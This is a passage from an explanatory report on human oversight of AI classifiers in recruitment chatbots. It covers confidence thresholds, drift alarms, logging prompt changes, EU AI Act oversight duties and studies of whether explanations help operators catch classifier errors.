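| 0.80 | 150 | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 110 | 3 | 90 | 17 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 prevents five wrong answers and gives the recruiter 15 more questions to read. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 prevents three and adds 40. The recruiter can decide whether either change is worthwhile without knowing what a confidence of 0.80 means mathematically.

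Kuksenok and Martyniv summarised the last two columns in a "carefulness" score, the share of declined questions that the classifier would have got wrong, and used it to compare their classifier with two commercial ones. In this example, the score falls from 0.50 at a threshold of 0.60 to 0.19 at 0.90. It should not be the only guide to choosing a threshold, because here it is highest at the setting that lets 15 wrong answers through.

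The threshold also affects how long job-seekers wait. Almost half of the traffic on jobpal's chatbots came outside working hours, so at a threshold of 0.80, about 25 of the 50 questions passed on each day would have to wait until someone came to work, even though the chatbot would have answered most of them correctly right away. A company might use a lower threshold at night and tell job-seekers that a recruiter will check the answer in the morning.

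Some messages should go to a person even if the classifier is 99% sure of the topic, such as a job-seeker's report of discrimination at an interview. The recruiter can list such topics in advance. Moderators need a similar list for threats of violence or suicide, where a delay could be dangerous.

Each new version also needs its own table, because a different model or a reworded prompt may raise all the scores. Almost everything might then score above the old threshold of 0.70.

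### Noticing when the questions change

Drift can begin outside the chatbot. If the company opens an office abroad, job-seekers may start asking about visas. If interns start getting free travel, the questions stay the same but the stored answer becomes wrong. A program can detect the visa questions because they look different from earlier ones, but only a person can know that the travel policy has changed. Someone should therefore review the affected topics whenever company policy changes.

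An interface can watch several figures for signs of drift:

- **The share of questions passed to a recruiter.** A rise suggests unfamiliar questions.
- **The share of questions under each label.** A sudden increase in Salary may mean that job-seekers are asking about a news story, or that an edit went wrong.
- **The share of answers that recruiters correct.** This is closer to what matters, but depends on how carefully they read.
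- **Errors in a small random sample.** This is the only one of the four that can reveal confident mistakes nobody has noticed.

An alarm needs limits wide enough that ordinary variation doesn't set it off. At a threshold of 0.70, the recruiter's chatbot passes on 12.5% of its questions, or 175 out of 1,400 a week. Chance alone will seldom move this number below 138 or above 212, the points three standard deviations from the average. Application deadlines and job fairs cause larger swings, so limits based on past weeks are better than limits calculated from a formula.

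Such alarms hardly work when there is little traffic. A chatbot like jobpal's quietest one might get 20 questions a week and pass two or three of them on. The same rule would sound the alarm only at seven, when the share of questions passed on had nearly tripled. Two recruiters can read all 20 questions themselves, so they don't need an alarm.

Kuksenok and Martyniv found that new topics either disappeared when a temporary problem ended or became a regular part of what people asked. The recruiter can therefore keep a new topic in the question bank provisionally for a month or two before deciding whether to make it permanent.

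### Changing a prompt without spoiling the record

*Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* describes how changes accumulate in a classifier that runs every day. The three researchers who wrote it work at Google, where product teams collect hundreds or thousands of written survey responses a month. In 2022 the researchers began building conventional classifiers to sort the responses, but few teams adopted them because labelling enough training examples took about as long as sorting by hand.

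Their second system uses Google's language model Gemini. A researcher writes a name and a short description for each category, and every day the program labels the new responses and updates a dashboard. One team tested it on old responses that a researcher had already sorted by hand. They measured precision and recall, read the responses that the program and the researcher had labeled differently, revised the descriptions and tested again. Most of the development work was refining the categories, which people who didn't write code could do.

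Old texts that people sorted by hand make a test set that takes little work to assemble, and many companies already have some in a spreadsheet. The team needs to set some of them aside for testing before it starts revising the prompt.

Changes to category descriptions also make trends on a dashboard harder to interpret. If complaints about poor performance double in March, the product may have got worse, or somebody may have widened the description of that category. The dashboard should mark the date of every edit on the chart. It can also run the new prompt on the previous few months of responses, so that the whole line uses the same definition.

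The recruiter's record for one edit could be a few lines long:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and person | 3 March, by the recruiter for internships |
| What changed | Costs of applying, training, travel and housing go to Internships |
| Reason | Five questions about paying for something had gone to Salary |
| Settings | Full prompt, name and version of the language model, threshold of 0.70 |
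| Test | 300 held-back questions: nine corrected, three newly wrong, two undecided |
| Way back | Restore the version of 12 January |

Someone who later wonders why the question about travel money goes to Internships can find the answer there. If the reason and the test aren't recorded, a colleague may remove the sentence and bring back the original five errors.

The Google researchers also point out that people who sort responses by hand get to know their users, and that this knowledge fades when a program does the sorting. No record can make up for that loss. The researchers recommend reading responses regularly even when the figures look fine.

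### What EU law requires of human overseers

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example, and its *Employment* page adds tools that automatically match people to jobs and rank them. A chatbot that only answers questions about pay and deadlines is probably not high-risk. The classification depends on what the system is for and how the company uses it, as IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains, so being a chatbot does not by itself exempt a system. Several of jobpal's chatbots also helped people search for jobs. If a company added a function that ranked applicants, the rules would very likely apply.

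The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on oversight. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse a decision
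- stop the system safely.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.

These duties will apply to high-risk recruitment systems from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists the late arrival of technical standards as one reason, and most of those standards were still in development as of October 2026.

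A weaker duty, which also covers ordinary chatbots, requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI systems they work with. The original Act required companies to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the 2026 amendment dropped that requirement as too burdensome, particularly for small companies.

The list in Article 14 closely matches the problems at jobpal, including passive approval. But for passive approval, it requires only that overseers can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. A warning on the screen might help meet that requirement without making anyone read more carefully. Hiding the label on one question in 20 would show whether overseers are reading carefully.

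High-risk systems already in use before December 2027 must follow the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that relies on this exemption will need a record of what it changed and when.

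## Testing whether operators understand the classifier

Under the EU's rules, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do. Recruiters who say they understand a chatbot may still be unable to predict its answers or notice its mistakes, so researchers use several measures of understanding. An explanation can improve one measure while making another worse.

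### What each measure can show

In forward simulation, a person predicts the label the classifier will give a new text. A recruiter who understands the four-word classifier would predict Salary for "Do I have to pay to apply?", even though the right label is Internships. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a text and the label the classifier gave it, then predicts the label of an edited version. If the question becomes "Is there a fee to apply?", the correct prediction is Internships, because "pay" is gone.

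| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | Whether the operator knows how the classifier behaves | Whether the operator would notice a wrong label |
| Spotting wrong labels | How many mistakes get past the operator | Whether the operator knows what caused them |
| Quality of corrections | Whether the operator's changes help with new texts | Understanding, because correct labels improve a classifier even if the operator has no idea how it works |
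| Time | What the explanation costs or saves | Whether faster work is also more careless |
| Reliance | How often the operator accepts right labels and wrong ones | The operator's reasons |
| Ratings | Whether people like the interface and would use it | Whether their beliefs about the classifier are correct |

A study of reliance should measure both how often operators accept the classifier's correct labels and how often they accept its wrong ones, which is over-reliance. If the study counts only the correct labels, an operator who accepts everything will get a perfect score.

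Suppose 40 recruiters each review 100 questions that the chatbot has labelled, 20 of them wrongly. Half of the recruiters see explanations.

| Average per recruiter | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Time | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Right labels accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong labels caught, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 84 |

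The recruiters with explanations are happier and faster, and they make more correct decisions. But they let through 12 wrong labels instead of eight, so the explanations have made the review worse if the company wants it to catch mistakes. These recruiters accept more labels, both right and wrong, which raises their number of correct decisions because most of the labels are right. Accepting every label unread would also produce 80 correct decisions.

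An experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on a model that estimated apartment prices had a similar result. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) cites it as a case where explanations helped people predict a model's output. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) reports that the experiment also found that people who saw all the model's internals were worse at detecting its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in.

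### Predicting what a text classifier will do

Many early tests of forward simulation were too easy. If people see an explanation of the decision they have to predict, the explanation may reveal the answer, as LIME's does when it displays the predicted probability. People can also score well by labeling each text correctly themselves, because most classifiers are usually right.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids both problems. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One classifier judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four stages:

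1. Participants studied 16 examples with the right label and the classifier's label.
2. They predicted the classifier's labels for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the labels for the same new cases again.

The classifier was right on half of the new cases and wrong on the other half, so anyone who just gave the right label would score 50%. A second test used counterfactual simulation, also before and after people saw explanations.

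The study compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence almost guarantees the label. The prototype method shows a similar training example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the label. The fourth combined LIME with these three. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of the labels correctly for film reviews and 70.7% for the income data.

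| Explanation | Change for film reviews (points) | Change for income data (points) | Rating for film reviews, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 |

These changes combine the two tests. LIME clearly helped with the income data, but no explanation clearly helped with text. The margins of error for film reviews were around ten points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of four or five points.

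When Hase and Bansal combined the text and income data instead, the prototype method raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. That result needs to be replicated, because they made 20 such comparisons and about one would look significant by chance.

The explanations did not always give participants enough information to predict the classifier's labels. In one case, the classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and participants had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" made the first label almost certain, but this didn't help with the second sentence, which lacks that word. After seeing one of the five kinds of explanation, only seven of 13 people predicted the second label correctly.

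Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. LIME got the highest rating for film reviews but barely improved participants' predictions. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with anything from a 2.9-point fall to a 5.2-point rise in the chance of a correct prediction. A team therefore can't choose between explanations just by asking people which is clearest.

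*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same before-and-after design to explanations that language models give of their own answers, with both people and language models as predictors. Using models is cheaper, and Mayne and colleagues used only models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model standing in for a person can bypass the explanation. A test with language models can help a team discard bad explanations early, but it can't show what a recruiter would learn from the rest.

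### Agreeing with the classifier when it is wrong

For years, studies reported that explanations helped people make better decisions with AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was nearly always much more accurate than the people (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020). In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. In such a study, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will raise their accuracy, even if they don't understand how it works.

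Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, many of whom failed the screening, leaving about 100 in most groups. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with help from a neural network that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words.

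With beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding highlights for the chosen label made no real difference to overall accuracy (88%), because people with highlights did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. The LSAT questions, which had written explanations, showed the same pattern.

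Book reviews were an exception. Highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were obvious and people learned from them to be careful.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both labels when the AI's confidence in its answer was low. People became less likely to follow those answers, but their decisions did not improve significantly. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The group that saw the expert's highlights was not significantly more accurate.

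*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the data on reviews and found that most of the highlights added almost nothing to what people could already work out. In a separate study of deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved decisions. People are poor at spotting deceptive reviews unaided, so they may have had more to learn from the explanations. A recruiter judging job-seekers' questions is probably more like the people judging beer reviews, since both can understand the text without help.

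Another reanalysis, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), favours collecting the person's and the AI's judgements separately and then combining them. This works only if the recruiter judges before seeing the chatbot's label.

### The same test with language models

Language models write explanations that are much more persuasive than a few highlighted words. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the questions were hard enough that most people had to depend on the model's answer. Adding an explanation raised agreement from 67% to 78% when the answer was right, and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. People rated the justification at 5.5 out of 7 in both cases. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation also reduced the share who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. This may be the most harmful effect for an operator, because people often discover faults by asking another question.

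Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with GPT-5's answers, and picked the questions so that six of GPT-5's ten answers were right. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study.

| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
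|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-5's explanations helped people use its right answers and also catch its wrong ones, so explanations don't always cause over-reliance. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group corrected no more than half of the wrong answers.

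The benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles. In another of the paper's experiments, 27 people first solved puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. After they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% and their confidence hardly changed. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, although their accuracy didn't improve (48.8%).

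The difference may arise because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question, line by line. If so, an explanation of a text label should point to something the operator can verify. For example, operators can easily compare "The job-seeker is asking what the company pays" with the job-seeker's question, but they can't easily do the same with a claim about which words mattered to the classifier.

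### Seeing improvement where there is none

Operators who correct a classifier also have to judge whether it is improving. Honeycutt and colleagues tested this judgment in three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%. They told some participants that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, but it never did.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
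| People in the analysis | 107 crowdworkers | 144 crowdworkers | 94 computing students |
| System's task | Find faces in photographs | Label textbook passages as history or computer science | Same as experiment 2, with the order varied |
| Length | Three rounds of 30 images | Three rounds of 15 passages | Three rounds of 15 passages |
| Most detailed feedback | Drawing and deleting boxes around faces | Choosing the five most relevant words | Choosing the five most relevant words |
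| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy over the rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |

After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage. At the end, they rated their agreement with three statements about trust, including one about whether the system performed reliably. In the first experiment, they also judged how much the system had changed. In the other two, they rated the relevance of the five words the classifier had highlighted in each passage.

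The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that giving feedback on images lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Trust did not differ significantly between people who drew boxes and people who only marked each result right or wrong, and the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). The only clear effect was that people who drew boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed. The abstract's claim does fit the team's 2020 study, which supplied the data for two of the four groups in this experiment.

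In the text experiments, the type of feedback made no clear difference to trust, estimated accuracy or the ratings of the words. But people in every group thought the classifier was improving, including those who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect a change. In the third experiment, they also found the highlighted words more relevant by the last round.

These people misjudged the trend even though they could usually tell right labels from wrong ones. The researchers had excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of the system's errors or fewer than 75% of its correct results.

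Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the text classifier's reasoning because the relevance of a word is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a missed face is plainly a mistake. The experiments can't confirm this, because the two tasks differed in other ways too. For example, the text classifier explained its decisions, while the image system only drew boxes.

Either way, a recruiter's feeling that the chatbot has improved since the last edit is much weaker evidence than a test on held-back questions.

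### Explanations without a way to correct the classifier

An explanation can show an operator what is wrong with a classifier without giving them a way to fix it. Smith-Renner and colleagues studied how people react to this in two experiments with 180 crowdworkers each. Participants imagined sorting their boss's emails about hockey and baseball. Each saw 20 emails with a classifier's labels, and half also saw the three words that had most influenced each label. A third of the participants could correct labels, a third could name three words the classifier should use, and a third could do neither.

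In the first experiment, the classifier was right only 76.5% of the time. Explanations made people more frustrated with it and less willing to trust or use it, while letting them give feedback had the opposite effects. People therefore had the worst experience when they got an explanation but couldn't give feedback. The two effects added up, with no sign that being unable to give feedback made the explanations themselves more frustrating.

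The lower trust may have been justified, since the classifier mislabelled almost one email in four. Among people who saw explanations, 81% considered it not good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw none. In the second experiment, where the classifier was 94.4% accurate, 80% of people who saw explanations considered it good enough, compared with 65% of those who saw none. Explanations seem to have helped people tell a poor classifier from a good one, so a fall in trust does not always mean that explanations have failed.

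Asking people to name useful words without showing them the words the classifier used lowered their trust in the better classifier. People may want to know why a program needs such detailed help before they give it.

The researchers applied everyone's feedback afterwards to measure its quality. In the first experiment, the suggested words raised accuracy to 86.2% and the corrected labels raised it to 83.6%. Seeing explanations changed these figures by less than 0.2 points. The explanations affected how people felt about the classifier but not the quality of their corrections. In the EluciDebug experiment, people with explanations and word controls made better classifiers, but they could also see the effects of each change and keep adjusting.

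Many participants also misunderstood when a classifier learns. Of the 60 people in the first experiment who gave no feedback, 53% thought the classifier would now correctly label an email it had mislabeled before. Only 13% explained that it had nothing to learn from. An interface should state whether and when a correction changes the classifier.

### Explanations in a no-code tool

Operators are most likely to build their own classifiers in tools that need no programming. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added explanations to one such tool, DashAI, and tested them with ten novices and ten machine-learning experts. The study covered only classifiers that used tables of data, not text.

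The tool offered three kinds of explanation. One showed how changing a column's value affected the prediction, another ranked columns by how much accuracy fell when their values were shuffled, and the third used Kernel SHAP to explain a single decision. Every participant managed to produce and analyse the ranking, 90% managed the first kind, and 80% managed Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP was the hardest, but it is the closest to what a recruiter needs because it explains one particular label. With text, it would have to cover every word in the question instead of a fixed set of columns.

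Participants gave the explanations a median of 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for trust and completeness. Novices tended to be more positive than experts, though the difference could be due to chance. Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that the system was predictable. But everyone saw explanations, so the study had no comparison group, and no participant had to predict a decision or find a mistake. The study is a useful first step because it shows that novices could use the explanations and liked them, but novices had no way of checking whether the explanations they rated as accurate were correct.

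### A study that a team could run

A company that sells chatbots to employers could test its explanations on recruiters who already maintain one. Each recruiter would work with questions from their own company on a copy of the chatbot, so that mistakes made during the test don't reach job-seekers.

1. **Form two groups.** The team randomly chooses half of the recruiters at each company to see explanations. The others see only the label and its confidence. Both groups get the same tools for making corrections.
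2. **Plant a fault.** The team changes some training examples so that an ordinary word, such as "travel", pulls questions towards Salary. Honeycutt and colleagues did something similar by reversing the evidence for three words. This is better than displaying a false label, because a faithful explanation can then reveal a fault that the classifier really has.
3. **Test predictions.** Recruiters study 20 labelled questions and predict the chatbot's labels for 20 others, half of which it gets wrong. They then study the first 20 again, with explanations for one group only, and repeat their predictions.
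4. **Test the review.** Each recruiter checks 60 more questions, 12 of which have wrong labels. Colleagues who aren't taking part agree on the right labels beforehand. The recruiters know that there are some mistakes but not how many. The team records the wrong labels they catch, the right labels they reject and the time they take.
5. **Test corrections.** Recruiters have 20 minutes to fix what they found. The team runs each corrected chatbot on 300 held-back questions.
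6. **Ask for opinions.** Questions about trust and satisfaction come last, so that they don't affect how carefully people work.
7. **Test again after a month.** The team uses new questions and a different fault, so remembering "travel" is no help. Nobody sees explanations during the prediction test, which shows what people have retained. For the review, each group gets its usual display back, which shows whether people still use the explanations once the novelty has gone.

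The number of recruiters depends on how much their results vary. Suppose the number of wrong labels caught has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two. Each group then needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / 2² ≈ 25

That makes 50 recruiters. With two to four at each company, the study would need between 13 and 25 companies.

The team should write down before the study what would count as failure. Otherwise it will be tempting to report whichever measure improved.

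| Result | Why it is a failure |
|---|---|
| Predictions improve equally in both groups | Practice accounts for the improvement. |
| Recruiters with explanations catch fewer wrong labels | The explanations cause over-reliance, even if satisfaction rises. |
| Recruiters with explanations catch no more wrong labels but take much longer | The extra reading isn't worth the time. |
| Both groups' corrected chatbots do equally well on held-back questions | The explanations don't help people repair the classifier. |
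| The advantage disappears after a month | People haven't retained what they learned, or have stopped reading the explanations. |
| Only the ratings improve | People like the explanations but don't work better with them. |

A difference of less than two wrong labels would be inconclusive, because 50 recruiters are too few to detect it reliably. A company with three recruiters can't run the full comparison, but it can plant a fault and watch them look for it. If all three approve the questions about travel with the explanation in front of them, the company has found a problem that a satisfaction survey would probably have missed.
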